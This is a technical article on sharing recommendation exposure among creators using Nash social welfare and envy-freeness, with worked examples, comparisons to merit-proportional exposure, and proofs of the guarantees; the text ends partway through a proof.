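# Nash social welfare and envy-freeness as rules for sharing recommendation exposure among creators

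## Exposure, fair division and harms to creators

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user from a stock too large for anyone to look through. The items can be videos, songs, posts, hotels or job applicants. Each item has a creator, the person or firm that made it or offers it, whose audience and income depend partly on where the software places it. Fair division is the branch of economics that studies how to share limited goods among people who want different things. One of its standard rules is to maximize Nash social welfare (NSW), the product of everyone's benefits. Another is envy-freeness, which requires that nobody would do better with somebody else's share. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) applied both to recommendation, treating users' attention as the good and the items as the parties that share it. *Balancing Fairness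 and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) extends this approach to matching platforms, where the software recommends people on each side to people on the other.

### From a score to a ranked list

Most recommenders predict how relevant each item is to a given user, meaning the chance that the user will respond well to it, and then sort the items by that prediction. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual method. A model learns from logs of past clicks, purchases and viewing time to represent each user and each item as a short list of numbers, and it combines the two lists into a score. If the numbers stood for comedy and romance, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The software then shows the user the highest-scoring items, in descending order.

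Let e(k) be the share of users who look at position k, and r(u,i) the relevance of item i to user u. The value of a list to user u is the sum, over positions, of e(k) times the relevance of the item there. Since e(k) falls as k grows, putting a more relevant item above a less relevant one always raises the sum, so sorting by relevance gives the user the most valuable list. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, trace this argument to the Probability Ranking Principle, which dates from when the items to rank were library books, and ask whether it still suits rankings of people, whose livelihoods are at stake.

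The problem arises because people start at the top and most stop early, so lower positions get less attention, e(k), whatever they contain. A common formula sets e(k) in proportion to 1/log(1+k). If the first position counts as 1, the second gets 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from the positions it appears in. These calculations assume the position-based model, in which a position's attention depends only on its rank and not on the neighbouring items.

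Exposure is scarce because its total is fixed. Three positions carry 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13 units per visit, whoever fills them, so any gain for one item is a loss for another. Tiny differences in relevance can decide who loses. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job: three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. (A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who search would find the applicant suitable.) The women's average relevance is 0.03 lower, but sorting by relevance puts all the men above them. The men then average 0.71 of the first position's attention and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure, which is roughly the difference between the two averages, but relative to the men's average the women get 45% less.

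De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor leaves attention concentrated at the top of the list, because the concentration comes from the list itself and not from errors in the scores. In real systems, clicks on the current list also become training data for later ones, so the model gets little evidence that an item that started low belongs higher.

### Sharing a position by lottery

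Only one song can take first place in a list, and there may be no envy-free way to share a good that can't be split, such as one prize between two contestants. The strongest results in fair division concern goods that people can split into any fraction, such as flour or money.

Stochastic ranking makes a position divisible. The platform draws a new list on each visit from a set of probabilities, instead of keeping one fixed order. A song that comes first with probability 0.3 has a 0.3 share of the first position.

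Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so setting a probability for each is impractical. Singh and Joachims instead use a square table that gives the chance of each item landing in each position, which takes only 100 numbers for ten items. Exposure depends only on these chances. Every row of the table sums to 1 because each item must land somewhere, and every column sums to 1 because each position must hold something. A classical result, the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition, turns any such table into a lottery over ordinary lists. Suppose song A should come first half the time and second half the time; song B first half the time, and second or third a quarter each; and song C second a quarter of the time and third the rest. Drawing the order ABC with probability 1/4, ACB with 1/4 and BAC with 1/2 gives these probabilities.

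The table also includes the at-most-one constraint, which prevents a song from filling two places in the same user's list. Classical fair division has no such limit on how much of the goods one party may take, and the limit complicates the theory once users look at more than one position.

These shares are also averages. A musician with a 30% share of the top position for one listener appears there on some visits but not on most. The musician's actual exposure comes reliably close to its average only over many listeners and visits.

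### What a share is worth

Each good, then, is a place in front of a particular user, such as the top of one listener's list. Saito and Joachims value a share of these places by its impact, which is what the exposure yields to the item. In their main case impact is expected contact with interested users:

The impact of item i is the sum, over all users u and positions k, of e(k) × r(u,i) × (the probability that i is at position k for u).

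Unlike exposure, impact includes only attention from people who might care about the item, so showing a jazz record to a thousand metal fans produces a lot of exposure but very little impact.

Their worked example has two items and two users. Suppose the items are one song each by two musicians, Ada and Ben, and the users are two listeners, Lena and Omar. Ada's song has a relevance of 0.8 to Lena and 0.5 to Omar, and Ben's has a relevance of 0.3 to Lena and 0.4 to Omar. Each listener looks only at the top place, so the goods to divide between Ada and Ben are Lena's top place and Omar's.

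The formula makes value additive, so a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Lena's place and half of Omar's are worth 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 to Ada. The main alternative is concave value, or diminishing returns, where each further unit adds no more than the one before. For example, a star with a million plays may gain less from the next thousand than a beginner would. Additivity is a strong assumption about how creators benefit from exposure, and the guarantees that follow depend heavily on it.

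Sorting by relevance gives Ada both places because both listeners prefer Ada's song. Ada's impact is 1.3 and Ben's is zero. In this set-up the value to listeners equals the sum of the impacts, so sorting is itself a rule for dividing exposure. It maximizes that sum, regardless of who gets it.

Before 2022 the usual remedy was merit-proportional exposure, which gives each item exposure in proportion to its total relevance. Ada's total is 1.3 and Ben's is 0.7, so Ada gets Lena's place and 30% of Omar's, and Ben gets the other 70% of Omar's. Saito and Joachims object that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to relevance rather than, say, to its square. They also object to the outcome, which leaves Ben with an impact of 0.28, less than the 0.35 he would get from a random order.

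| Way of dividing the two places | Ada's impact | Ben's impact | Sum | Product | Ben's gain from a swap with Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Merit-proportional exposure | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.23 | none |
| Largest product (NSW) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.32 | none |

### Nash social welfare

The last row of the table gives Lena's place to Ada and Omar's to Ben. The product of the impacts is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, higher than under any other division. Moving a tenth of Omar's place from Ben to Ada would raise Ada's impact by about 6%, from 0.80 to 0.85, and cut Ben's by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.36, so the product would fall to 0.306. In general, the rule compares percentage gains with percentage losses, which is why maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. An item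 with zero impact makes the whole product zero, so the rule gives every item some impact whenever possible.

The product comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which presents a theory of what two rational people should agree on when both can gain from a deal. Nash listed conditions that a fair bargain should meet: no other deal should be better for both, people in symmetrical positions should gain equally, and removing options they would not have chosen should change nothing. Only the deal with the largest product of gains satisfies them all. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions whose values add up. Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Jack also gave up a hat, the gains would be 14 and 3. The sum would still be 17, but the product would drop from 60 to 42.

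Nash's theory fixes each person's scale of value only up to a multiplier, and the division that maximises the product is the same whatever the multiplier. If all of Ben's numbers double, perhaps because each play earns him twice as much, every product doubles and the best division doesn't change. A rule that maximises the sum would in that case switch Omar's place from Ada to Ben. The product rule therefore has an advantage for a platform that can't tell what a play is worth to each musician.

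The theory also needs a zero point. For Nash, this is the outcome if the two people fail to agree, and in ranking it is no impact. An increase from one play to two therefore counts as much as an increase from a thousand to two thousand. A musician who relies on plays for income may not value the two increases equally.

### Tests that a division can pass or fail

An allocation is envy-free if no party, judging by its own values, prefers another's bundle to its own. Under merit-proportional exposure, Ben would get 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 from Ada's share but gets only 0.28 from his own, so he envies her. Under the allocation with the largest product, Ben has 0.4 and would get 0.3 from Ada's share, while Ada has 0.8 and would get 0.5 from his, so neither would gain from a swap. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, credits the test to the economist Duncan Foley in 1967, though Jan Tinbergen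 had written about it in 1953 after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. Thomson also warns that the word "envy" is misleading, since the test involves only an exchange of bundles, not feelings. On a platform, a program makes the comparison from predicted relevance without asking the musicians, so Ben may still resent an envy-free result.

Few real allocations are exactly envy-free, so researchers measure how far they fall short. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes Mean Max Envy, the average over all items of the most each could gain by swapping allocations with another item. In the example it is 0.35 for sorting by relevance and 0.07 for merit-proportional exposure.

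An allocation is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Random order is not Pareto optimal, because switching to the allocation with the largest product raises Ada from 0.65 to 0.80 and Ben from 0.35 to 0.40. Sorting by relevance is Pareto optimal even though Ben gets nothing, so Pareto optimality rules out waste but is a weak test of fairness.

Proportional share requires that each of n parties get at least 1/n of the value it would put on everything. Both places together are worth 1.3 to Ada and 0.7 to Ben, so their minimums are 0.65 and 0.35. Random order gives them the same impacts, and Saito and Joachims base their own version of the minimum on that fact. Their test, dominance over uniform ranking, requires that no item do worse than it would in randomly ordered lists and that at least one do better. They reason that a platform that pushes creators below this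 minimum actively harms them and is likely to lose them.

Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes divides goods through an imaginary market. Every party gets the same amount of play money, each good gets a price, and the prices are adjusted until everyone is buying the best bundle they can afford and nothing is left over. If Ada and Ben have one coin each and each place costs one coin, Ada buys Lena's place (worth 0.8 to her, against 0.5 for Omar's) and Ben buys Omar's (worth 0.4 to him, against 0.3 for Lena's), so both places sell. Ben could have afforded Ada's place but preferred Omar's, which is the core of the proof that such a division is envy-free.

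This market and the Nash product give the same division here, a result that goes back to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale's 1959 model of horse-race betting. Brown and Lin (2012) restate the model in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*. Each bettor has a budget and an opinion about every horse's chances, and a horse pays less the more money the crowd has put on it. In equilibrium, people bet only on the horses that offer them the best ratio of believed chance to money staked. Eisenberg and Gale proved that such an equilibrium exists and that its odds are unique. In the recommendation version, musicians replace bettors, places in listeners' lists replace horses, relevance replaces believed chances, and the price of a place replaces the money staked on a horse. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, credit Eisenberg and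 Gale with showing that the market outcome also has the largest product when value is additive, and credit the equal-incomes version to Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*. With diminishing returns, the two rules can give different divisions, and the one with the largest product may no longer be envy-free.

### Harms to creators

Ada and Ben have one song each, so counting songs is the same as counting creators. On a real platform one creator may own thousands of items, and a rule that treats each item as a claimant gives that creator thousands of claims. The tests above also don't cover income or what happens from one month to the next. Five harms are closely enough related to how exposure is divided that a fairness rule might be expected to limit them, though how often each occurs is a separate, empirical question.

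- Too little exposure to earn from: a creator's items get some attention, but less than the creator needs to cover the cost of making them and carry on.
- Concentration on a few creators: a small number of creators collect most of the attention, and everyone else divides the remainder.
- Unstable reach: a creator's exposure swings so much from one item or one month to the next that the creator can't plan around it, even if the long-run average would be enough.
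- Hidden demotion: the platform lowers a creator's items in the rankings without telling the creator, who sees only that views have dropped and can't find out why or appeal.
- Dilution by mass uploads: other people publish items in very large numbers, for instance with automated tools, and the same attention has to stretch over many more claimants. Existing creators lose exposure although their own work and its relevance to users haven't changed.

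## Theorems for additive value

In the example with Ada and Ben, the division with the largest product passed every test, while sorting, merit-proportional exposure and random order each failed at least one. Saito and Joachims prove that if each user looks at only one place and impact is additive, the ranking that maximizes the product is always Pareto optimal and envy-free, and no item has less impact than it would in random order. For lists with several places, the ranking is still Pareto optimal, but the other two guarantees are only approximate.

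### The optimization problem

The platform has to choose a probability for every combination of user, item and position. Write x(u,i,k) for the chance that item i lands at position k in user u's list. The NSW ranking is the choice of these numbers that maximizes

the product, over all items i, of (the sum, over users u and positions k, of e(k) × r(u,i) × x(u,i,k)).

The expression in parentheses is the item's impact. The probabilities for each list must form a table in which every row and column adds up to 1.

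Describing the rankings in a market with 100 users and 50 items takes 250,000 numbers, one for each combination of user, item and position. *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (2024) merges all the positions that nobody looks at into one dummy position, so lists with five visible places need only 30,000.

The problem's size does little harm because every local maximum is also a global maximum. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of concave functions, and a lottery between two valid rankings is itself a valid ranking, so a program that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck at a poor solution. Matching platforms lack this property because a match needs both people to notice each other and so depends on two sets of lists at once. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* works around this by improving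 one side's lists at a time.

### The proof by prices

Suppose each listener looks at only one place. Let x(u,i) be musician i's share of listener u's place, and let V(i) be the musician's impact, the sum over listeners of r(u,i) × x(u,i). The at-most-one constraint holds automatically, since a single place can't hold the same song twice. The proof requires every song to be relevant to at least one listener, because otherwise the product of impacts is always zero.

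Pareto optimality is immediate. If another ranking raised one musician's impact without lowering anyone else's, its product would be larger.

For envy-freeness, consider what happens when musician i gets a little more of listener u's place. The sum of the logarithms grows at the rate r(u,i)/V(i), which is the value of the place to the musician per unit of impact the musician already has. Call the highest of these rates, over all the musicians, the price p(u) of the place. At the optimum, only musicians with the highest rate can hold any of the place. If someone with a lower rate held some, moving a sliver of it to a musician with the highest rate would increase the sum. So for every musician and every listener,

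r(u,i)/V(i) ≤ p(u), with equality wherever x(u,i) is more than zero.

*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) states the same conditions for markets in general. *Scalable Fair Division for 'At Most One' Preferences* (Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2019) explains that these numbers are properly called prices because, together with the division, they form a market equilibrium in which everyone has a budget of one unit of play money.

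A musician's spending is the sum of p(u) × x(u,i) over all listeners. Wherever the musician holds a share, p(u) equals r(u,i)/V(i), so the sum is V(i)/V(i), or one coin. Every musician spends the same amount because every logarithm in the objective has the same weight.

By the inequality, each place u in Ada's bundle is worth at most V(Ben) × p(u) to Ben. Her bundle costs one coin in total, so it is worth at most V(Ben) to him, which is the value of his own bundle. The same holds for any two musicians, so no musician envies another.

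The random-ranking floor follows from the same argument, applied to all the places together. The n musicians have one coin each and together hold the whole of every place, so the prices add up to n. All the places together are therefore worth at most n × V(Ben) to Ben. A random order would give him 1/n of every place, so his impact under it can't exceed V(Ben).

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give a shorter proof of the floor. If Ben values his own bundle at least as much as each of the n bundles, he values it at least as much as their average. The n bundles together make up everything, so that average is 1/n of his value for everything. Envy-freeness therefore implies the floor when value is additive and no place is left empty, and in that case one of Saito and Joachims's two axioms follows from the other.

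*Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves without using prices that the division with the highest product of values gives every party at least 1/n of its value for everything. If some party had less, shrinking every share slightly and giving that party the amount freed would raise the product, so the original division can't have maximized it.

Several divisions may tie for the largest product, but *Matching Markets* (2021) states that each creator's utility and the prices are the same in all of them.

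### Four divisions at the same prices

In Saito and Joachims's example, the optimum gives Lena's place to Ada and Omar's to Ben, so Ada's impact is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4. For Lena's place, Ada's rate is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and Ben's is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. For Omar's place, Ada's rate is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and Ben's is 0.4/0.4 = 1. The highest rate for each place is 1, so each place costs one coin. Each musician holds only the place for which they have the highest rate, and spends one coin.

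Sorting by relevance gives Ada two coins' worth of places and Ben none. Merit-proportional exposure gives Ada 1.3 coins' worth and Ben 0.7, equal to their total relevance because each place costs one coin. Under both rules, Ben has less to spend than Ada, envies her share and falls below his floor of 0.35.

Random order gives each musician an identical bundle worth exactly one coin, so neither envies the other. But each spends half a coin on the place that the other should hold. The NSW division keeps the budgets equal and swaps those halves.

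### How badly merit-proportional exposure can do

*Beyond Exposure* (2026) still describes merit-proportional exposure, a competing rule, as the most commonly used fairness metric in online ranking. Ben's shortfall in the example is modest, but Saito and Joachims's Theorem 3.4 shows how large such a shortfall can become.

The theorem uses a market with n users and n items in which the relevance of item i to user u is (n − u + 1)(n − i + 1)/n². When n = 10, the best item has relevance 1 for the keenest user and 0.1 for the least keen, while the worst item has relevance 0.1 and 0.01 for the same two users. Users differ in how much they like items overall, but they all rank the items in the same order. The worst item's total relevance is a tenth of the best item's, so the rule gives it a tenth as much exposure.

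As the market grows, the worst item's position worsens without limit. It receives at most 4n/(n + 1)² of the impact it would have under random order, and the best item's share would be worth at least (n + 1)/2 times as much to it as its own share.

| Items and users | Worst item's impact, compared with random order | Value of the best item's share, compared with its own |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 33% | at least 5.5 times |
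| 100 | at most 4% | at least 50 times |
| 1,000 | at most 0.4% | at least 500 times |

Low relevance reduces both the exposure an item gets and what each unit of that exposure yields. Under random order, it reduces only the yield per unit.

The theorem alone can't settle whether this is unfair or just what happens to a song that everyone likes least, since it assumes that every item deserves at least what a random order would give it. A stronger objection is that the rule can hurt users and most items at once. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some markets, merit-proportional exposure leaves users worse off and spreads exposure more unequally than a rule that maximizes a sum of concave functions of everyone's benefits. In large markets of this kind, strictly enforcing the proportions leaves users with about five-sixths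 of the value they would otherwise have.

A simple example is a market with 101 equal groups of listeners, each with its own favorite song at relevance 1. One of these songs is also a radio hit, with relevance 0.5 for the other hundred groups. Sorting gives every group its favorite and every song the same exposure, so there is nothing to correct, and maximizing NSW gives the same allocation. But the hit's total relevance is 51 times that of any other song, so merit-proportional exposure gives it 34% of all attention. The other hundred songs each lose a third of their exposure, and the listeners' total value falls by about 16%.

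Exposure can't always be proportional to relevance. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) points out that items with almost no relevance still have to go somewhere in the list. If a list has two items, and its positions get attention 1 and 0.5, the lower item gets a third of the exposure even if its relevance is 1% of the other's. The paper therefore enforces proportionality in one direction only, so that the more relevant items can't get more than their proportional share but the less relevant ones can.

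Proportional exposure also requires a measure of merit. *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets* (2020) uses average relevance but allows other functions to suit the application. Saito and Joachims consider this freedom the rule's basic defect. They also object to counting exposure without regard to who sees it. A job site could show men to employers with high-paying jobs and women to employers with low-paying ones, and still give everyone the correct amount of exposure.

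The natural fix is to make impact, rather than exposure, proportional to total relevance. Saito and Joachims dismiss this rule because it leads to random order when applied to individual items. That is true for a single list or when all users agree, but not in general. In their example, the best division that follows the rule gives Ben all of Omar's place and 4% of Lena's. Ada's impact is then 0.77 and Ben's is 0.41, and each gets 59% of the impact they would have with both places. Both do better than under random order, and neither envies the other.

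Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study a rule of this type, which maximizes the lowest such percentage. It guarantees the floor because random order is always available and gives everyone 1/n. The price proof does not apply to it, because the musicians' budgets generally come out unequal. Still, it is a more serious alternative to NSW than Saito and Joachims acknowledge.

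### Errors that cancel

NSW has a practical advantage over merit-proportional exposure when the platform's predictions are wrong. Suppose a model has little data on Ben's style of music and predicts half his true relevance to every listener, 0.15 for Lena and 0.2 for Omar. This also halves V(Ben), so every rate r/V stays the same, as do the prices and the division. Ben still gets Omar's place, and his true impact is still 0.4. Under merit-proportional exposure, the same error would cut his total predicted relevance from 0.7 to 0.35 and his true impact from 0.28 to 0.17.

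Economists use the term scale invariance for this insensitivity to multipliers. *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026), which applies Nash social welfare to image search, lists scale invariance among the axioms it satisfies.

Scale invariance also removes one way to cheat. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) discusses systems that give some people priority over others, such as fast lanes on a road. If priority depends on the absolute level of urgency, people have a reason to exaggerate it. Under the product rule, a musician would gain nothing by buying enough fake clicks to double a song's predicted relevance to every listener. Fake clicks aimed at particular listeners could still help the musician, though Kroer and Peysakhovich note that in a large market nobody gains by misreporting their own values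 to the equal-income mechanism.

Errors that differ between listeners do not cancel. Suppose the model mistakes Ben's audience and predicts 0.4 for Lena and 0.1 for Omar. The NSW division then gives Ben 81% of Lena's place and none of Omar's. This is envy-free and above the floor under the predicted values, but Ben's actual impact is 0.24, well short of the 0.35 he would get from random order. The proof applies to the predicted values, so it protects a creator only to the extent that the platform knows roughly who the creator's audience is.

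### When users agree

The same property causes the rule's worst failure. Suppose Omar's taste matches Lena's, so Ada's song has a relevance of 0.8 to both and Ben's has 0.3 to both. The NSW ranking gives each musician half of the total exposure. The listeners' total value is then 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, the same as under a random order, while sorting by relevance would give 1.6.

Ada's impact is now 0.8 times her exposure, and Ben's is 0.3 times his. Multiplying a creator's impact by a constant doesn't change which allocation maximizes the product, so these factors don't affect the result. The rule therefore treats a song that everybody likes less the same as a song whose relevance the model has underestimated for everybody. So with any number of songs, if all listeners agree on how good each one is, NSW gives every song equal exposure.

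When all listeners are alike, musicians care only about how much exposure they get. A musician with less exposure than another will envy that musician, so every envy-free ranking gives all musicians the same amount. No envy-free rule can therefore serve these listeners better than random order does, whatever its objective.

The market in Theorem 3.4 also has this structure. Its users differ in how keen they are but agree on how the items compare, so NSW gives every item exactly its random-order impact. Because no item does strictly better, the ranking fails the second half of Saito and Joachims's dominance axiom, and their theorem should include an exception for this case.

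If each user sees one item and the market is large, merit-proportional exposure gives users 80% of the value that sorting would, while NSW gives them 50%. The example in which merit-proportional exposure does worst for items is also the one in which NSW does worst for users.

Outside this case, the price proof shows that a musician's impact exceeds the floor unless the musician's relevance to each listener is exactly proportional to the price of that listener's place. Differences in taste are therefore the only source of gains over random order, and the possible gains grow as listeners differ more.

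Greenwood and colleagues prove a related result for their own rule. In one example, half the users love the first of two items and barely like the second, and the other half feel the opposite. Giving everyone their favorite is also the fairest division for the items, so fairness doesn't reduce user utility. If all the users prefer the first item, any exposure for the second makes them worse off. Guaranteeing the second item 30% of its best possible impact lowers user utility by roughly 30% of its maximum.

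The next result covers any number of items and two types of user with opposite preferences. Item fairness harms the worst-off user most when nearly everyone belongs to one type, and the harm falls steadily as the split approaches half and half. Most audiences lie between these extremes, sharing some judgments of quality but differing somewhat in taste.

### Bringing merit back

Saito and Joachims offer a variant, α-NSW, for platforms that want to give users more weight. It raises each item's impact to a power before multiplying, and the power is the item's total relevance raised to α. Equivalently, it maximizes

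the sum, over all items, of (total relevance)^α × log(impact).

With α = 0 every weight is 1 and the rule is ordinary NSW. Larger values favor items with more total relevance.

The price proof still works when each musician spends (total relevance)^α coins instead of one, which makes income depend on merit. Saito and Joachims show that no musician envies another once each bundle's value is divided by its owner's income, and that each musician's impact is at least their random-order impact multiplied by their income relative to the average. *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division* (2020) proves the same kind of guarantee for markets with unequal budgets in general. At α = 1, Ada has 1.3 coins and Ben has 0.7, so Ben's guaranteed impact falls from 0.35 to 0.245. At α = 2, it is 0.16.

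| Rule | Ada's share of Omar's place | Ada's impact | Ben's impact | Listeners' total | Ben's impact if he had Ada's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSW (α = 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| α-NSW, α = 1 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| Merit-proportional exposure | 30% | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.42 |
| α-NSW, α = 2 | 42% | 1.01 | 0.23 | 1.24 | 0.47 |

In this example the division doesn't change until α reaches about 0.76, when Ada can buy part of Omar's place. Once α passes about 1.1, Ben envies her and falls below his floor. At about 1.6 the rule gives the same division as merit-proportional exposure. Saito and Joachims highlight α = 1, which gives listeners slightly more than NSW does and still passes both tests. They say this holds only in particular cases, so a platform would have to check its own.

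When users agree, α-NSW gives each musician exposure proportional to their total relevance raised to the power α, whereas plain NSW gives all musicians equal exposure. If both listeners rate Ada's song at 0.8 and Ben's at 0.3, α = 1 gives Ada 73% of the exposure and raises the listeners' total from 1.1 under plain NSW to 1.33. With α = 2, she gets 88% and the total rises to 1.48.

With α = 1, the repaired rule, α-NSW, reduces to the old rule of merit-proportional exposure when listeners have the same tastes. Saito and Joachims had objected that nobody had justified making exposure proportional to merit instead of merit squared, which is what α = 2 gives. Their appendix also proves that if impact means exposure alone, the weighted envy test with α = 1 is the same condition as merit-proportional exposure. Where tastes differ, α-NSW still has the advantage of sending each song toward the listeners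 who like it most, but the platform must again choose how much more exposure a better song should get, this time by setting α.

The old rule's weaknesses also return. If the model predicts half of Ben's true relevance to everyone, his impact at α = 1 falls from 0.36 to 0.22, because the error now reduces his income. In the market of Theorem 3.4, the worst item gets 2/(n + 1) of its random-order impact at α = 1, about 2% when there are a hundred items.

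Other methods let quality count without giving items unequal incomes. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* also has a setting α, but it moves the objective between the sum of expected matches and their product. Do and colleagues include both users' and items' benefits in the objective, with a weight that sets how much each side matters. If both sides have equal weight and every benefit enters as a logarithm, Ada gets 67% of the exposure when the two listeners agree.

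The weight is as much a free choice as α, but it is at least openly a choice between users and creators, not a claim about what a song deserves. This method also doesn't restore the protection against bad predictions. If the model halves Ben's predicted relevance to both listeners, Ada's share rises to 72%. No rule that uses only predicted relevance can avoid this, because an underrated song and a song that people like less can have the same predictions, so a rule that gives less exposure to one must give less to the other.

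## Theorems for several slots and diminishing returns

When each user looks at one slot and impact is additive, every item spends exactly one coin. Each item could therefore have bought any other's bundle, so none is envious. Longer lists break this equal spending because an item can run out of slots it is allowed to take. Diminishing returns also break it because an item can run out of users worth reaching again. An item's value is then concave, and the allocation that maximizes the product of values can leave it envious, but the envy is bounded.

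### Two videos and three places

Kroer and Peysakhovich credit the computer scientist Nisarg Shah with a small example of the problem. Restated for recommendation, it has two videos and two users. User A gives equal attention to two slots, while user B looks at only one. Video 1 has a relevance of 1 to both users. Video 2 has a relevance of 0.01 to A and 1 to B.

The at-most-one constraint lets each video fill only one of A's places, so A sees both videos and the platform can divide only B's place. If video 1 gets a share x of it, the impacts are 1 + x and 0.01 + (1 − x). Their sum is always 2.01, so their product is largest when they are equal, at x = 0.005. NSW therefore gives video 2 99.5% of B's place. Video 1 has an impact of 1.005, but would have 1.995 with video 2's places.

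| Division of B's place | Video 1's impact | Video 2's impact | Product | Video 1's impact with video 2's places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSW: 0.5% to video 1 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.995 |
| Half each | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.5 |

A random order would give each video half of B's place, so NSW also leaves video 1 a third below its random-order floor. Neither division makes users worse off, because B likes both videos equally.

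The equal impact of the two videos doesn't justify the NSW division, because it depends on the units. In Shah's original numbers, the second party values the two goods at 1 and 100 instead of 0.01 and 1. The division is the same, but the second party ends up with 100.5 and the first with 1.005.

The prices show where the earlier proof fails. Both videos have a rate of 1/1.005 for B's place, so it costs about 0.995 coins. For A's places, video 1's rate is also about 0.995, and video 2's is only 0.01. Video 1 would take both of A's places without the constraint, but video 2 has to hold one of them, so the price can be no higher than 0.01. Video 1 then spends 0.01 on A and 0.005 on its small share of B's place, while video 2 spends its whole coin. Video 1 could afford video 2's bundle and would prefer it.

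Kroer and Peysakhovich account for the unspent money with a personal surcharge. If video 1 had to pay an extra 0.985 for its place with A, it would spend exactly one coin and the conditions for the optimum would hold again. But no other video pays that surcharge, and the proof of envy-freeness requires all videos to face the same prices.

### Near-identical items

The bounds on envy and on shortfall from random order tighten when every item has enough close substitutes. Saito and Joachims adapt this result to rankings and call two items ε-twins if their relevance to every user differs by at most ε. If users look at K places and every item has at least K + 1 ε-twins, each item's envy and shortfall are at most a constant multiple of ε. The theorem also requires the number of items to grow no faster than the number of users.

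Suppose that users look at two places and that three videos are exact copies. A user's list has room for only two of them, so at least one copy appears with probability below 1. Because that copy is below the cap, it pays no surcharge. The other two have the same relevance and, at the optimum, the same impact, so they have the same rate for that user's places. The public price that stops the first copy from taking more is therefore high enough to stop them too. Nobody pays a surcharge, everybody spends a full coin at the same prices, and the earlier proof applies again.

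Tripling Shah's market shows the effect. With three copies of each video, three users like A and three like B, the copies of video 1 can fill all the A-type users' places, so these users no longer see a video they dislike. Each copy of video 1 gets two-thirds of a place with each A-type user, for an impact of 2. The copies of video 2 share the B-type users' places and have an impact of 1 each. Each copy spends one coin, so a place costs half a coin with an A-type user and one coin with a B-type user. A copy of video 1 would get an impact of only 1 from the places of a copy of video 2, so the envy is gone.

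Whether a real catalogue contains twins depends on its size, the variety of its items and how many numbers describe each item. Kroer and Peysakhovich prove that twins appear in large low-rank markets, where each party and each good has a short list of numbers and these lists determine the values. Most recommenders compute relevance scores this way. If the lists stay the same length and their numbers stay within a fixed range, every item eventually has close neighbours as the catalogue grows.

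"Eventually" can require a very large catalogue. Suppose that two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each video, that the videos are spread evenly, and that two videos count as twins if their first numbers fall in the same tenth of the range and so do their second numbers. Lists of ten places require eleven videos in each of the resulting 100 cells, or about 1,100 videos. With ten numbers per video, the total rises to 110 billion. Real catalogues cluster, which helps, but a video unlike any other may still have no twins.

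Kroer and Peysakhovich's appendix contains a weaker condition. An item's surcharge for a user is small if at least one other item still has room in that user's list, has similar relevance to that user, and has a similar total impact. The two items can otherwise appeal to quite different people. Large surcharges are therefore most likely in small pools, such as a handful of applicants for a specialised job, and for an item that already reaches everyone who likes it when no comparable item is competing for those users.

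### A limit for any concave value

Garg and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds without twins. If every party's value is concave, never falls as its bundle grows, and is zero for an empty bundle, then at the NSW optimum each party values its own bundle at least half as much as it values any other party's. They call such a division half envy-free.

The proof extends the argument by prices. Let V(i) be musician i's value for their own bundle and x(u,i) their share of place u. Let g(i,u) be the slope, meaning the rate at which V(i) would grow if the musician got a little more of place u. With additive value the slope is just the relevance. The price p(u) is again the highest g(i,u)/V(i) of any musician, and only musicians at that highest rate hold any of the place. (Where a value curve has a corner, any slope between those on either side of it can serve.)

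The first step caps spending. Musician i spends

S(i) = the sum, over places u, of p(u) × x(u,i) = the sum of g(i,u) × x(u,i), divided by V(i).

With diminishing returns, the last unit of a bundle is worth no more than the average unit. Valuing the whole bundle at the slope of its last units therefore gives at most V(i), so S(i) is at most one coin. With additive value, the last unit is worth as much as the average, so S(i) is exactly one coin.

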